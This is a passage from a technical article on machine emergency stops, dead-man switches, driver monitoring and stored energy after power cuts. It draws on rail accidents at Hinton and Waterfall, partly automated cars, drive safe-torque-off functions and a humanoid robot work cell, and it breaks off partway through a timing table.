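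The timer started only when the hand left the pad, so these figures exclude the time taken to notice a malfunction and decide to stop. Collins had also told the men to expect many malfunctions, and each had practised 20 stops. The difference between the best and worst positions was about 0.06 seconds, in which an arm at teaching speed moves 1.5 centimetres. Collins's advice to put the button on the same surface as the other keys is easy to follow, but the gain is small compared with how much people's reaction times vary.

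The larger button was faster in every position, by 2 to 17 milliseconds. Fitts' law predicts a much bigger advantage, at least 50 milliseconds for any reach longer than an inch. The difference may be smaller because people slap an emergency button with the whole hand instead of aiming a fingertip at it, so the exact width matters less. Hitting the button at all may matter more than hitting it quickly. In a 1986 experiment with common machine buttons, people were slower to press a guarded button than an unguarded one, and they failed more often. A three-inch mushroom button also did better than an unguarded seven-eighths-inch button. A guard prevents accidental presses, so a designer who removes it accepts some nuisance stops in return for a faster and more reliable emergency stop.

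All of these subjects had the button in front of them. At a factory that Helander and Karwan visited, operators cleaned the tip of a welding robot about 30 times a day from a position where they couldn't reach the emergency stop. The factory also had two robot models with quite different pendant layouts, which confused the operators and could make someone lose a moment searching in an emergency.

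### Getting the signal to the machine

A wired emergency stop interrupts a current. A radio link has no current to interrupt, so designers use a stream of short messages to confirm the connection, and a watchdog timer at the machine forces a stop if no message arrives in time. *Reliable Low Latency Wireless Communication Enabling Industrial Mobile Control and Safety Applications* (Melnyk, Tesfay and colleagues, 2018) gives an interval of 4 to 8 milliseconds between messages for wireless control panels in factories. The timeout is typically less than 30 milliseconds, and in some applications less than 10.

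A shorter wait causes more nuisance stops, as with the portable stop of Beuster and colleagues. Suppose a panel sends a message every 8 milliseconds and one message in 100 gets lost. A watchdog set to 10 milliseconds would trip at every loss, more than once a second. Set to 30 milliseconds, it would trip only after three losses in a row, which would happen about every two hours if losses were random. Radio losses tend to come in bursts, for instance when something large moves between the antennas, so it would probably trip more often.

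Ordinary Wi-Fi is poorly suited to such a stop because devices compete for the channel. Melnyk and colleagues simulated two safety devices, each sending a message every 8 milliseconds, on a network shared with augmented-reality equipment. With few other devices, the average safety message arrived within 8 milliseconds, but the slowest always took longer, and one late message can stop the machine. When the access point instead assigned turns to the devices by urgency, no safety message was late.

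Fabian, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Athena*, built a remote emergency stop for a tracked rescue robot from about €83 of parts. The handset sends the state of the stop 20 times a second over Bluetooth and another short-range link, and about nine times a second over LoRa, a long-range link. If the robot receives nothing on any link for 300 milliseconds, it cuts power to its motors.

The stop was switched a thousand times in each of five settings. The delay averaged 8 milliseconds in three of them, which were in clear view at 12 metres, behind a pillar, and through a glass door. Through a stone wall it averaged 33 milliseconds, and the slowest signal took 128. With only LoRa switched on, the average was 249 milliseconds and the longest delay was 268. The robot can drive at 1.5 metres per second, so it could travel 19 centimetres before the slowest signal through the wall arrived. If every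 link failed, it could travel 45 centimetres before the watchdog tripped.

The test measured how long the motor power took to come back after a release, not how long it took to go off. Fabian and colleagues chose this because voltage lingers in the measuring circuit after a cut, and because the watchdog could have cut the power by itself and confused the result. A release message should take as long to arrive as a stop message, so the figures are good evidence of the delay over the radio links, but they don't establish how quickly the motors lose power.

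A watchdog also has to be in the right place. In 2022 and 2023, researchers drove two trash-barrel robots around public plazas in New York by remote control. *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (Bu, Bremers and colleagues, 2024) reports that in early tests, when a robot lost contact, its motor controller kept carrying out the last command it had received. A robot that drove out of range just before the stop command arrived therefore kept moving. The operators had to hold down a button to make a robot move, but releasing it didn't stop the robot if the message couldn't get through.

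Software on the operator's side could not fix this, because the failure had cut it off from the robot. Bu and colleagues turned on a watchdog in the motor controller, which shut down the motors after one second without a command. The operator's system had to keep sending commands even when the robot was meant to stand still. One second is much longer than a factory panel would allow, and a robot at walking pace would cover more than a metre in that time. The delay may still be a sensible compromise for a slow barrel on a plaza with patchy reception.

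### Coming to rest

A machine takes time to stop after it receives the signal. *Appendix B* of the robot maker Epson's documentation defines stopping time as the time from the stop signal until the motor stands still. Epson publishes graphs of stopping time and distance for each model at different speeds and loads, using the longest result among several arm extensions. The figures apply when only one joint is moving and the signal arrives at that joint's highest speed. An arm that moves several joints at once may travel a different distance, so a buyer who needs the exact figure has to measure it.

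If the brakes slow the arm at a steady rate, the stopping time rises in proportion to the speed, but the stopping distance rises with the square of the speed. An arm that needs 0.4 seconds to stop from 2 metres per second travels 40 centimetres while braking. From the teaching speed of 25 centimetres per second, the same brakes would stop it in 0.05 seconds, within about 6 millimetres.

Near a slow robot, then, almost all of the delay is the person's reaction time. At 2 metres per second, braking matters too. The arm travels just over a metre during a 0.53-second reaction and another 40 centimetres while braking. Large arms can need much more room to stop. At the end of a two-metre arm, the 17 to 63 degrees in DGUV's braking example would be an arc of 0.6 to 2.2 metres. In other machines, the whole system is slow to respond. The humanoid robot cell of Ding and colleagues has a worst-case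 response time of about 1.1 seconds.

### How far away is far enough?

Sometimes the hazard stays where it is and the person moves towards it. In the 1970s, American safety researchers studied how long a lawnmower blade could safely keep turning after the user let go of the handle, which they treated as a question of how long a person takes to reach the blade. The mower industry proposed seven seconds. Consumers Union, a product-testing organisation, proposed three or four after a brief study of college students.

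For factory machines, ISO answers the question with a formula in ISO 13855, its standard on where to put light curtains and similar safeguards. The older form of the formula was S = K × T + C. The third edition, published in November 2024, replaced it with this one:

S = K × T + D_DS + Z

S is the smallest permitted distance between the safeguard and the hazard. K is the speed at which a person approaches, and T is the time from when the safeguard detects the person until the machine is safe. D_DS is how far a person can reach past the safeguard before it reacts. The trade magazine Controls, Drives & Automation identifies it as the successor to C. Z is an extra allowance for things such as measurement error and weakening brakes.

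Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a manufacturer of safety equipment, gives K as 2,000 millimetres per second for a reaching hand and 1,600 for a walking person. T includes the response of the safety controls, the time the machine takes to stop and a tolerance. Anyone who measures it has to use the longest of ten measurements. The distance can never be less than 100 millimetres.

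If a machine becomes safe 0.3 seconds after a hand breaks the light curtain, D_DS is 100 millimetres and Z is zero, then the distance at hand speed is 2,000 × 0.3 + 100, or 700 millimetres. Because this is more than 500 millimetres, the designer may recalculate with the walking speed, which gives 580 millimetres.

The calculation includes no human reaction time, because nobody has to notice anything or press a button. If the factory replaced the light curtain with a colleague at an emergency stop, and the colleague took 1.42 seconds, like the slower people in Sugimoto's experiment, T would rise to 1.72 seconds and the distance to almost 2.9 metres. This assumes that the colleague is watching at the right moment. The example illustrates why ISO doesn't accept an emergency stop in place of a safeguard.

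If the machine itself is moving, the 2024 edition adds a term to the formula for how far the hazard travels before it stops. A vehicle moving at 1.5 metres per second, with a control delay of 0.3 seconds and a braking time of half a second, covers 45 centimetres before braking and about 38 during braking. A person walking towards it covers another 1.28 metres in the same 0.8 seconds, so the vehicle has to detect the person at least 2.1 metres away, before any allowances.

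All of these distances depend on how fast people really move. ISO describes its speeds as proven in practice, but they don't cover people who run, jump or fall. For mechanical presses, OSHA's *Machine Guarding eTool* quotes an American rule that assumes a hand speed of 63 inches (1.6 metres) per second. Jensen and Stobbe (2016) question that figure in *Safe Distance for Machinery Actuators*. Many presses start when the operator pushes two buttons, one with each hand. The buttons are supposed to be far enough from the dies that the operator can't reach in before the dies have closed. But an operator who sees that the part is crooked may instinctively reach in to straighten it.

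Jensen and Stobbe cite a NIOSH experiment on a simulated press with 60 machine operators, of whom 40 per cent could reach faster than 1.6 metres per second. In their own experiment, nine male engineering students used the same press with the buttons in different positions. Hand speed rose with distance, because on a longer reach the hand spent more of the time at full speed. With the buttons in one of the lower positions, the average was 2.24 metres per second, which is faster than even ISO's figure for hands. Nine young men aren't typical of press operators, but a safe distance has to protect the fastest workers as well as the average ones. For a press whose dies close in 0.3 seconds, the American rule puts the buttons 48 centimetres away. A hand moving at 2.24 metres per second would get there in 0.21 seconds, while the dies were still closing.

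## Do dead-man switches notice that the operator has failed?

A dead-man switch requires the operator to keep sending a signal, usually by holding a control, and stops the machine when the signal ends. This removes the slowest part of an emergency stop, because nobody has to notice the danger, decide to act or reach for a button. Permissions for AI agents that expire unless a person renews them use the same idea.

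No dead-man switch can measure whether a person is alert. It measures a stand-in, such as pressure on a pedal, and the designer has to hope that an alert person will keep the pressure up and an unconscious one won't. The machine stops needlessly if an alert operator's foot gets tired and slips, and it keeps running if the pressure continues after the operator has passed out. Making one error rarer tends to make the other more common, since a pedal that is comfortable to hold down for hours can also be held down by a limp leg or a piece of wood.

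Railways have used dead-man controls for about a century, and official inquiries into two train accidents examined them closely.

### Hinton: a pedal that crews blocked

On the morning of 8 February 1986, a Canadian National (CN) freight train ran past a stop signal near Hinton, Alberta, and collided with an oncoming passenger train, killing 23 people. *Report of the Commission of Inquiry into the Hinton Train Collision* (Foisy, 1986) found no fault in the signals or in the mechanical condition of either train.

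About 4.8 km before the collision, the freight train passed a signal for its driver to slow down and prepare to stop. It then passed the stop signal and was still doing about 95 km/h when it hit the other train. At that speed, the 4.8 km took about three minutes. The two trains were in sight of each other for the last 19 seconds, and neither braked.

The freight train's leading locomotive had a dead-man's pedal, which the engineer had to keep pressed to the floor. If the pedal came up, a whistle would sound, and six seconds later the brakes would come on and the engine would drop to idle. None of this happened, and Foisy could not establish why.

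The engineer may have blocked the pedal. Many crew members testified that engineers habitually held it down with something other than a foot, sometimes for an entire trip, though not when a supervisor was riding with them. Holding the pedal down for long periods was uncomfortable. Engineers could also disconnect it by breaking a seal and turning a valve. In 1985, government inspectors checked the pedals in 5,341 locomotives and found 750, or 14 per cent, out of action. CN's senior vice-president of operations said he had known about the problem for years. The company had tried adjusting the pedal's tension and supervising crews more strictly.

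Foisy called it only a reasonable possibility that the pedal was blocked that morning. Colleagues who had worked with the engineer didn't know what he usually did with it. His foot may also have stayed on the pedal, since he had been seriously ill the year before and nobody in the crew had slept enough. Foisy stated that a working pedal would have prevented the collision only if the engineer's foot had come off it in time.

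### Waterfall: a pedal that nobody had to block

On 31 January 2003, a passenger train left Waterfall station, south of Sydney, accelerated under full power and overturned at about 117 km/h on a curve with a 60 km/h limit. The driver and six passengers died. According to a summary in Research Data Australia, a special commission of inquiry concluded that the driver had suffered a cardiac arrest and that the weight of his legs had kept the dead-man pedal set.

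The driver of this type of train could hold either a twist grip or a foot pedal, and letting go of both applied the emergency brakes. The pedal had to stay in a middle position, so pressing it too hard also stopped the train. The NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall Railway Safety Investigation* measured the pedal forces on the wrecked train and five others. Setting the pedal took 84 to 96 newtons, but the force could then drop to between 39 and 54 newtons before the brakes came on, so a weight of 4 to 5.5 kilograms was enough to hold the pedal once it was set. The design drawings gave a minimum force for setting the pedal but none for releasing it.

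The investigators then asked police volunteers of the driver's height and build to act unconscious in a train simulator, and repeated some of the tests in the cab of a moving train. A person weighing more than 110 kilograms could hold the pedal in position with just the weight of both legs. For someone of the driver's weight, about 118 kilograms, one leg was enough when the legs were crossed. A knee wedged under the desk or a foot caught under the heater also held the pedal in position. The twist grip sometimes stayed in place too, but the investigators couldn't reproduce that reliably.

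The railway had known about the problem for 14 years. The trains entered service in 1988, and that November an instructor reported that the weight of resting legs would hold the pedal. The manufacturer replied in 1990 that it couldn't reproduce the effect, and in 1991 that it was theoretically possible for a driver heavier than 115 kilograms. Risk assessments and studies followed, but nobody changed the pedal.

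Routine tests could not expose the fault because none of them checked the pedal with a limp leg resting on it. Drivers tried the pedal every day, and every 90 days a maintenance engineer pressed it until an indicator lit up. The system passed its functional tests even after the accident. The pedal would have counted as working in a reliability calculation, because every part did what its designers intended.

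In the Waterfall case, too, some drivers blocked the pedal, wedging the wooden stick of a red signal flag between it and the desk. The investigators found matching wear marks in the train's rear cab and in all 29 other cars they sampled. In eight cars someone had stuck a gum-like substance under the desk, apparently to keep the stick from slipping. Maintenance workers may have made some of the marks. There was no evidence that the driver who died had ever used a stick, and his legs, in the wrong position, held the pedal without one.

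Both trains carried a second person who could have stopped them. At Hinton, the conductor at the back of the freight train was supposed to confirm the signals with the engineer by radio and to pull the emergency brake if he got no answer. He got no answer but didn't pull it. The rule made the conductor a dead-man switch, but he still had to decide whether to brake, and a dead-man switch is supposed to remove that decision. At Waterfall, the guard didn't realise that something was wrong until the train failed to brake at the usual place, which was too late. Nobody had trained him to recognise a runaway train, and some guards were reluctant to challenge a driver.

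### Asking for a response

Vigilance devices require the driver to do something at intervals, which a stick holding down a pedal can't do. CN had developed one in the mid-1970s. If the driver went too long without using any of six train controls or pressing a reset button, a light flashed and a whistle grew louder. The time allowed ranged from 20 to 127 seconds, depending on the train's speed. The warning lasted about 23 seconds, and then the brakes came on.

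Such a device starts braking 43 to 150 seconds after the engineer's last action. If the Hinton engineer last touched a control as he passed the first signal, his train would have travelled 1.1 to 4 kilometres of the remaining 4.8 before the brakes came on. At the upper end of that range, a heavy freight train might not have stopped in time. Foisy saw a "strong possibility" that the device would have prevented the collision, which seems about right.

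The freight train did have the device, but in its second locomotive, where it was useless. Under an understanding with the engineers' union, CN had put the other locomotive in front because its cab was more comfortable. By 1985, CN had installed the device in only 459 of its roughly 1,800 locomotives.

The train at Waterfall had no vigilance device. It overturned about 70 seconds after full power was applied, and only the more advanced devices, which take account of the train's speed and the driver's actions, could complete their cycle in less than 60. A study for the special commission concluded that one of these would still have prevented the accident, because the train needed to lose only about 10 km/h to get round the curve. On another stretch of line, though, a train could reach a fatal speed before the cycle ended, so the investigators declined to treat vigilance devices as a complete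 substitute for the pedal. The pedal is fast when it works, and the vigilance device is slow but harder to fool, so there is a good case for having both.

A driver can also respond to a prompt without paying attention. Someone who gets a prompt every minute will press the button 480 times in an eight-hour shift, and an action repeated that often needs very little thought. A drowsy driver might silence the whistle out of habit without looking at the track. Habitual and attentive presses leave the same record, so it is difficult to find out how common this is. Counting ordinary use of the controls as a response, as CN's device did, reduces the number of prompts, but moving a lever doesn't prove that the driver has seen a red signal.

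Another approach is to monitor the train instead of the driver. Foisy described systems, already in use on several railways overseas, that brake automatically when a train disobeys a signal or a speed limit. Regardless of whether the engineer was asleep, ill or dead, such a system at Hinton could have detected that the train was speeding, that it didn't slow at the first signal, and that it could no longer stop at the second. Decades later, Canadian regulators were still looking at options for automatic braking, according to Railway Supply's *Hinton rail disaster witness recalls the silence in 1986*.

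### Letting go or clenching

A robot programmer holding an enabling device near a moving arm is usually awake, but a sudden fright can make the hand do the wrong thing. A simple two-position switch lets the robot move while the hand squeezes it and stops the robot when the hand opens, so the robot keeps moving if a frightened person grips harder.

*Ergonomic Necessity of Three-position Enabling Switches in the Safety of Machinery*, by Fukui, Matsumoto and colleagues, describes how the three-position switch deals with this through an off-on-off sequence. A light squeeze moves the switch from position 1 (off) to position 2 (on), which allows the robot to move. Opening the hand returns the switch to position 1 and stops the robot. Squeezing harder pushes the switch into position 3, which is also off.

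When the programmer's hand relaxes after a scare, the switch moves from position 3 back through the middle. If the contacts closed again there, the robot would restart just when the programmer thought the danger was over. The switch therefore has to stay off all the way back to position 1, and only a new squeeze can turn it on.

The force needed to hold the switch also matters, because programming a robot can take all day. If the middle position needed a strong grip, the hand would tire. If position 3 needed only slightly more force, a programmer concentrating on the work would keep stopping the robot by accident. IEC 60947-5-8, an international standard published in 2006, limits the force for the middle position to 10 newtons, about the weight of one kilogram, and requires at least twice the middle position's force to reach position 3. Miyauchi, Fukui and colleagues report in *Development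 and its application of Three-Position Enabling Switch considering Safety in Ergonomics* that two earlier switches both needed about 3 newtons for the middle position, while reaching position 3 took about 15 newtons on one and 25 on the other. Both left a much wider gap than the standard later required.

The published evidence that frightened people clench is thin. Both papers come from IDEC, a Japanese company that sells these switches, and neither reports an experiment on startled people. They rely on a note in the 1999 American robot standard, which states that tests have shown people either let go or grip tightly in an emergency. Miyauchi and colleagues also mention tests at a Japanese government safety institute but give no numbers. The standard on switch forces is not an independent endorsement either. Fukui and colleagues report that IDEC pushed for it, although experts from other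 countries unanimously agreed it was needed.

Data are missing on what share of people clench, how hard they clench and how long they take. In Sugimoto's experiment, some people took well over a second to let go of the button. Some of them may have clenched first, but they may equally have been slow to understand what was happening.

Still, the third position is justified even without a precise figure for how many people clench. If only one person in 20 does, a two-position switch fails that person in an emergency, and the extra position costs little. Most adults can squeeze with a few hundred newtons, so even the stiffer of IDEC's two switches should stop the robot if they clench at all. The claim about clenching is probably true, but it is much less well documented than its place in international standards suggests.

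### Hands on the wheel

Partly automated cars steer and control their own speed, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when the automation fails. The car needs a way to check that the driver is still there. Tesla's Autopilot originally did this by measuring the slight turning force of a hand resting on the steering wheel.

A weight on the steering wheel's rim produces much the same force as a hand. By 2018, drivers could buy a ready-made weight called the Autopilot Buddy. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, ordered the seller to stop selling it. Like the flag stick in the Sydney trains, it supplied the force that was meant to come from the driver.

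In December 2023, after a long NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. A software update added more prominent warnings and extra checks when the driver switched on automatic steering, and it suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Tesla agreed to the recall but did not accept the agency's analysis. Four months later, NHTSA opened a second investigation into whether the update was adequate, partly because updated cars were still crashing and drivers could reverse some of the changes. The argument continued into September 2026, when a Democratic member of Congress called on the agency to act against misuse of Autopilot and Tesla's more advanced Full Self-Driving system (*House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers*, Claims Journal, 2026).

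### Eyes on the road

Many newer cars point a camera at the driver's face. The camera image indicates attention better than a hand on the wheel does, and a weight on the wheel can't defeat the check, but the software still needs a rule for what counts as looking at the road.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, published its first ratings of these safeguards in March 2024. It rated one of the 14 systems acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor, according to CollisionWeek (2024). IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* reports that many cars did not adequately check whether drivers were watching the road or ready to take over, and that many gave reminders too late or too gently. Under IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards*, a car must monitor both the driver's gaze and hand position to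 earn a good rating.

Two fatal crashes in early 2024 show that a camera can miss an inattentive driver. Both involved Ford Mustang Mach-E cars in BlueCruise, a mode that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. In San Antonio, a Ford travelling at 120 km/h hit a stationary car and killed its driver. Eight days later in Philadelphia, another Ford travelling at 117 km/h in a 72 km/h zone hit two stationary cars and killed both drivers. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) found no sign that either Ford or its driver had braked or steered before impact. In both cases, the driver ahead of the Ford had swerved and missed the obstacle, although the one in Philadelphia then lost control and hit the barriers.

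The San Antonio driver had been looking at the car's entertainment and navigation screen. Ford's system ran a timer whenever the driver looked away from the road, but a brief glance ahead reset it. Suppose, for illustration, that the alert came after five seconds. A driver who repeatedly looked at the screen for four seconds and then at the road for half a second would never hear a warning, despite watching the road only 11 per cent of the time. At 120 km/h, the car would travel more than 130 metres during each look at the screen. Vigilance devices have long had the same weakness, since a response that takes almost no effort prevents the alarm from sounding. The NTSB wants monitoring systems to evaluate the pattern of glances over a longer period.

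The Philadelphia driver was impaired and had probably been using her phone. The camera could not tell whether she was watching the road or something held up in the same line of sight, so she could have looked at a raised phone without triggering an alert. Her eyes would have been in the position the device checked for, as the Waterfall driver's feet were.

Carmakers could fix both faults in software. The NTSB has recommended that Ford improve how BlueCruise keeps drivers attentive, and has called for federal performance standards for driver monitoring. The European New Car Assessment Programme, which rates cars for buyers, and IIHS already have stricter tests, but a poor rating doesn't stop a manufacturer from selling the car.

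## What can still do harm after the power is cut?

Emergency stops, light curtains and dead-man switches usually all cut power to the machine's motors. A motor without power can't hold up a load or slow one down, so what happens next depends on the energy already in the machine.

### Safe torque off, step by step

An electric drive converts the mains supply to direct current and stores some of the energy in capacitors. Power transistors then switch this current through the motor's windings in a precisely timed pattern, which makes the magnetic field rotate and the motor turn. Without the switching signals, the motor produces no useful torque, even with full voltage at the transistors.

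Safe torque off (STO) blocks those signals. According to ABB's *ACS880-07 Hardware Manual*, when someone opens a switch or a safety relay trips, the drive's STO inputs lose their voltage and the control unit cuts off the control voltage to the transistors. A running motor then coasts to a stop. The drive can't restart until the contacts close and the operator resets any faults.

According to Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, STO provides a category 0 stop without external contactors, which makes the system cheaper and quicker to respond. The same page describes the purpose of STO as preventing an unintended start, not stopping a motor. That description is accurate, even though many emergency stops rely on STO, because STO only removes the motor's torque and leaves friction to bring it to a stop.

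Friction can take much longer to stop a machine than its motor would, so cutting the power at once can leave the machine dangerous for longer. Suppose a grinding wheel with a moment of inertia of 0.1 kg m² turns at 3,000 revolutions per minute, and friction in the bearings exerts a torque of 0.5 newton metres. After STO, the wheel spins for about a minute. If the motor braked it with 20 newton metres instead, it would stop in under two seconds.

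The drive also stays electrically live. Schneider Electric warns that mains and capacitor voltages are still present after STO. SEW-Eurodrive, another drive manufacturer, considers its STO arrangement suitable only for mechanical work. Before electrical work, someone has to lock out the supply and then wait at least ten minutes for the capacitors to discharge. In an invented but ordinary case, capacitors of 1,000 microfarads at 560 volts hold 157 joules, the energy a 16-kilogram weight gains in falling one metre.

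### Holding up a load

A vertical axis is a part of a machine that moves up and down, such as the arm of a robot that lifts engines. The motor can hold it up during normal running, but when STO removes the motor's torque, a brake has to hold it up instead.

Electricity holds most such brakes open, so a power cut applies them. Beckhoff's *Holding brake* describes a type in which permanent magnets close the brake and a 24-volt supply opens it. Schneider Electric points out that STO disables the motor immediately. But the brake takes time to close, so nothing holds the load until it does.

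Suppose the gap lasts 0.2 seconds and the load starts from rest:

speed = 9.81 m/s² × 0.2 s = 1.96 metres per second

distance = ½ × 9.81 m/s² × (0.2 s)² = 0.196 metres

The load has fallen about 20 centimetres and is moving almost eight times as fast as the speed limit for teaching a robot. If the brake can exert 1.3 times the force of gravity on the load, only the extra 0.3 slows it down, and it falls another 65 centimetres before it stops. With a brake that exerts twice the force of gravity, it falls only another 20 centimetres. Friction and the inertia of the motor and gears make a real axis fall more slowly, so these figures are upper limits for a load that was at rest when the power went off. One that was already moving down would fall further.

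Halving the gap to 0.1 seconds would cut the distances to a quarter. A better solution is a category 1 stop, which can avoid the gap because the motor supports the axis until the brake has closed. DGUV's *Gravity-loaded axes* (2021) recommends category 1 stops for vertical axes where the risk assessment allows them, partly because they spare the brakes.

The gap also matters when STO activates for no reason. *The Safe torque off function*, a chapter of an ABB drive manual, lists two relevant ways STO can fail, by not activating on request or by tripping spuriously, and classes the second as a safe failure. That is reasonable for a conveyor, but a hanging load could drop several centimetres without warning.

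### Does the brake still hold?

Wear or oil can weaken a motor's brake until it no longer holds the axis. Workers may not notice this during production, because the motor supports the load whenever it has power. The weakness shows only when the power goes off, which may be when someone steps underneath.

DGUV therefore wants the machine to test its brake automatically. With the brake closed, the test applies 1.3 times the torque of the load and checks that the brake holds. The machine should do this at least every eight hours or once a shift, with the axis in a position where it can't hurt anyone. The test can make the load fall. SEW-Eurodrive's *Functional description of the static brake test* forbids anyone to be in the danger zone during a test and recommends that hoists have buffers or something similar in case the load drops.

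Passing the test shows that the brake can hold a stationary load, but not how well it stops a moving one, because friction behaves differently once the surfaces slide. DGUV warns that an axis may overrun a little further in an emergency stop even after a successful test. Beckhoff considers its holding brakes unsuitable for regular braking because the drive doesn't monitor their wear.

The protection DGUV expects depends on where people go. A single untested brake is acceptable only if nobody can get under the axis. If workers briefly reach in with their arms, the brake needs regular tests. If they can't avoid working underneath, DGUV expects a backup such as a second brake or a counterweight. For maintenance, even two ordinary holding brakes aren't enough. The axis needs a prop, a mechanical lock or a specially designed safety brake.

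These rules rest partly on judgement. ISO 13849-1 assumes that this kind of safety circuit is tested 100 times as often as its safety function has to act. DGUV considers that rate unnecessary given the accident history, and accepts that engineers then can't use the standard's simplified method to calculate a performance level. The compromise is sensible, but it means engineers don't have the kind of failure rate they quote for a stop button for the part that keeps the load from falling on a worker.

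### Faults in brakes and safe stops

A brake that closes when it loses power can still open if a fault supplies power to it. Kollmorgen's *AKD Backup FPGA Notice* (2017) describes this fault in a family of motor drives. If someone interrupted a software update and then switched the drive off and on again, the drive could start up on its backup software. That software could send 24 volts to the holding brake and open it, and an unsecured load could fall. Most people would restart a device after a failed update, so the sequence was plausible. Kollmorgen found the bug in its laboratory and knew of no incidents. It advised owners to secure the load, unplug the motor so that the brake stayed closed, or install corrected backup software.

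Rockwell Automation's *Kinetix 6200 and 6500 Safe Speed Control Module Unexpected Motion* (2020) describes a problem with controlled stops. If an axis came to rest just before a request for safe stop 1 or safe stop 2 arrived, the motor could move briefly before the drive reported a fault. (Safe stop 2 slows the motor and then keeps it powered.) Rockwell advised customers to switch to STO as a temporary workaround. That would avoid the problem with little drawback on a horizontal axis, but on a vertical one it would bring back the gap before the brake closes, which may be why the company warned that the right remedy depended on the application.

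Stopping too hard can also damage a machine. According to Universal Robots' *Software improvement to improve detection of mechanical damage* (2025), a software fault in the UR20 and UR30 arms could cause excessively harsh stops when the safety system detected an internal fault, whether or not the fault was real. Repeated harsh stops could weaken a joint until it broke, and the notice warns that this could kill someone within reach. The company had no reports of such failures. Its update removed the harsh stops and added a check for joints that were about to fail.

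In these three cases the manufacturers found the faults in their own tests and reported no injuries. The notices show that such faults get into products, but not that they are common. Similar faults occur outside factories. Health Canada's *Arjo Tenor Mobile Lift* announces the recall of a patient hoist because a defective brake component could let the patient drop suddenly, and tells users to take all affected lifts out of service immediately.

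Cutting the power can be dangerous even when the machine has detected the fault. *Finding the Faulty Joint*, a Universal Robots service page for the UR20, explains what to do when the robot reports a bad brake. The operator has to make sure that nobody is underneath before switching the robot off, because the arm will probably slide down once the power no longer holds it up.

### Pressure, springs and batteries

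Robot grippers often run on compressed air, and switching off the electricity doesn't necessarily release it. OSHA gives the typical pressure as 80 to 90 pounds per square inch. At the middle of that range, a cylinder 50 millimetres across pushes with about 1,150 newtons, roughly the weight of a 117-kilogram person.

If the valve opens and releases the compressed air, a gripper may drop a heavy part on someone, but if the valve stays shut, the gripper may go on crushing a finger. The designer has to choose for each cylinder, based on which accident is more likely. A gripper closed by a spring keeps hold of the part when air pressure is lost, but it also keeps hold of a trapped finger.

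Hydraulic machines use oil under pressure, and losing that pressure can be as dangerous as keeping it. OSHA warns that a burst or leaking line can let a machine's arm drop on a worker, produce a jet of oil strong enough to cut, or set a loose hose whipping. OSHA considers electric robots safer and faster to stop in an emergency than hydraulic or pneumatic ones.

A mobile robot carries its own energy supply. *NimbRo wins ANA Avatar XPRIZE Immersive Telepresence Competition* (Lenz, Schwarz and colleagues, 2023) describes a remote-controlled robot with two arms, a wheeled base and a 48-volt battery that can hold 1.44 kilowatt-hours, more than 30,000 times the energy in the capacitors of the earlier example. The robot's emergency stop disconnects the battery and shuts down the motors, sensors and computer. However, the battery stays charged, and damaged wiring between the battery and the switch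 could still cause a fire.

### Stopped in a bad position

An emergency stop holds the machine in position. If the arm has pinned someone, the brakes keep it there, and rescuers face the problem that the men with the first teach pendant could not solve in 1984. Many industrial robots have buttons that release the brakes by hand so that people can push the arm away. But releasing the brake on a joint that holds the arm up will let the arm drop, possibly onto the person beneath. Rescuers need to know before an accident that they have to support the arm first.

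Lenz and colleagues' robot has a second emergency stop, a wireless button, that makes rescue easier. It cuts power to the base so that people can push the robot away, but keeps the arms powered and holding still. The crew can then press buttons on an arm to move it by hand. This stop depends on the arms' controllers still working, which is a good reason to have the battery switch as well.

The cutout switches on the Boeing 737 MAX also left pilots with a dangerous position to undo. An automatic function called MCAS could push the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. On 10 March 2019 a faulty sensor triggered it on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which had left Addis Ababa with 157 people on board, according to the Ethiopian investigators' summary published by BEA, the French accident investigation agency. Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX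 Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis* reports that the pilots reversed only part of the movement with their electric trim switches. After MCAS had acted twice, they used the cutout switches, which interrupted it but left them only a hand-operated wheel to move the stabiliser. The setting had been 5.6 units at take-off. According to AVweb's *Report At Odds With Claim That Ethiopian Pilots Followed Boeing Guidance*, it was 2.3 after the cutout and then crept further nose-down to 2.1. In the cockpit transcript described in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, both pilots strain at the wheel and remark that it isn't working. Shortly before the crash, which killed everyone on board, MCAS pushed the nose down again. It can do that only if electric trim is active, so the crew had probably switched the power back on to use their trim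 switches again.

Workers who reach into a stopped machine can be hurt by the energy left in it or by someone restarting it. The *Safe torque off function* chapter of an ABB manual suggests using STO for short jobs such as cleaning, without switching off the drive's supply. STO prevents the motor from starting only while its contacts stay open, and a colleague who doesn't know that someone is inside may close them. Lockout prevents that, but it also has to deal with stored energy, which a padlock on the mains switch doesn't affect. For vertical axes, DGUV tells maintenance workers to lock the switch and also to prop up the axis or lower it to the bottom of its travel so that it can't fall.

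### A robot that falls without power

A walking robot can't lower itself in an emergency unless its motors keep working. If it loses power mid-step, it falls over, much as a drone drops when its rotors stop. Its safe state is therefore to stand still and keep its balance, which takes power and working sensors and control software. A bolted-down arm with good brakes stays put without any of these. Ding and colleagues call this difference the "fail-passive gap", because conventional safety standards assume that a machine becomes safe passively, once its energy is gone.

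To test how far those standards apply, they built a work cell for a Unitree G1, a commercially available humanoid. The robot walked between two stations in a space of 3 by 1.5 metres, picking up and putting down a one-inch cube. A conveyor partly enclosed the space, and a light curtain guarded the open side. If someone broke the light beam or pressed the emergency stop, a safety controller sent a stop command by radio to software on the robot. That software used the robot's own walking program to bring it to a balanced halt, and the robot could not move again until someone reset the system.

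The light curtain, button and safety controller are standard industrial components, and engineers can calculate their failure rates in the usual way. In a conventional machine, two contactors with a known and very low failure rate would then cut the power. The humanoid instead relies on a radio receiver program on an ordinary computer and a walking program whose failure rate nobody has established. Ding and colleagues therefore claim that the chain could be certified only up to the point where the stop command leaves the safety controller.

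The robot's own stopping also accounts for most of the delay:

| Stage | Time in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Light curtain detects someone | 11 |
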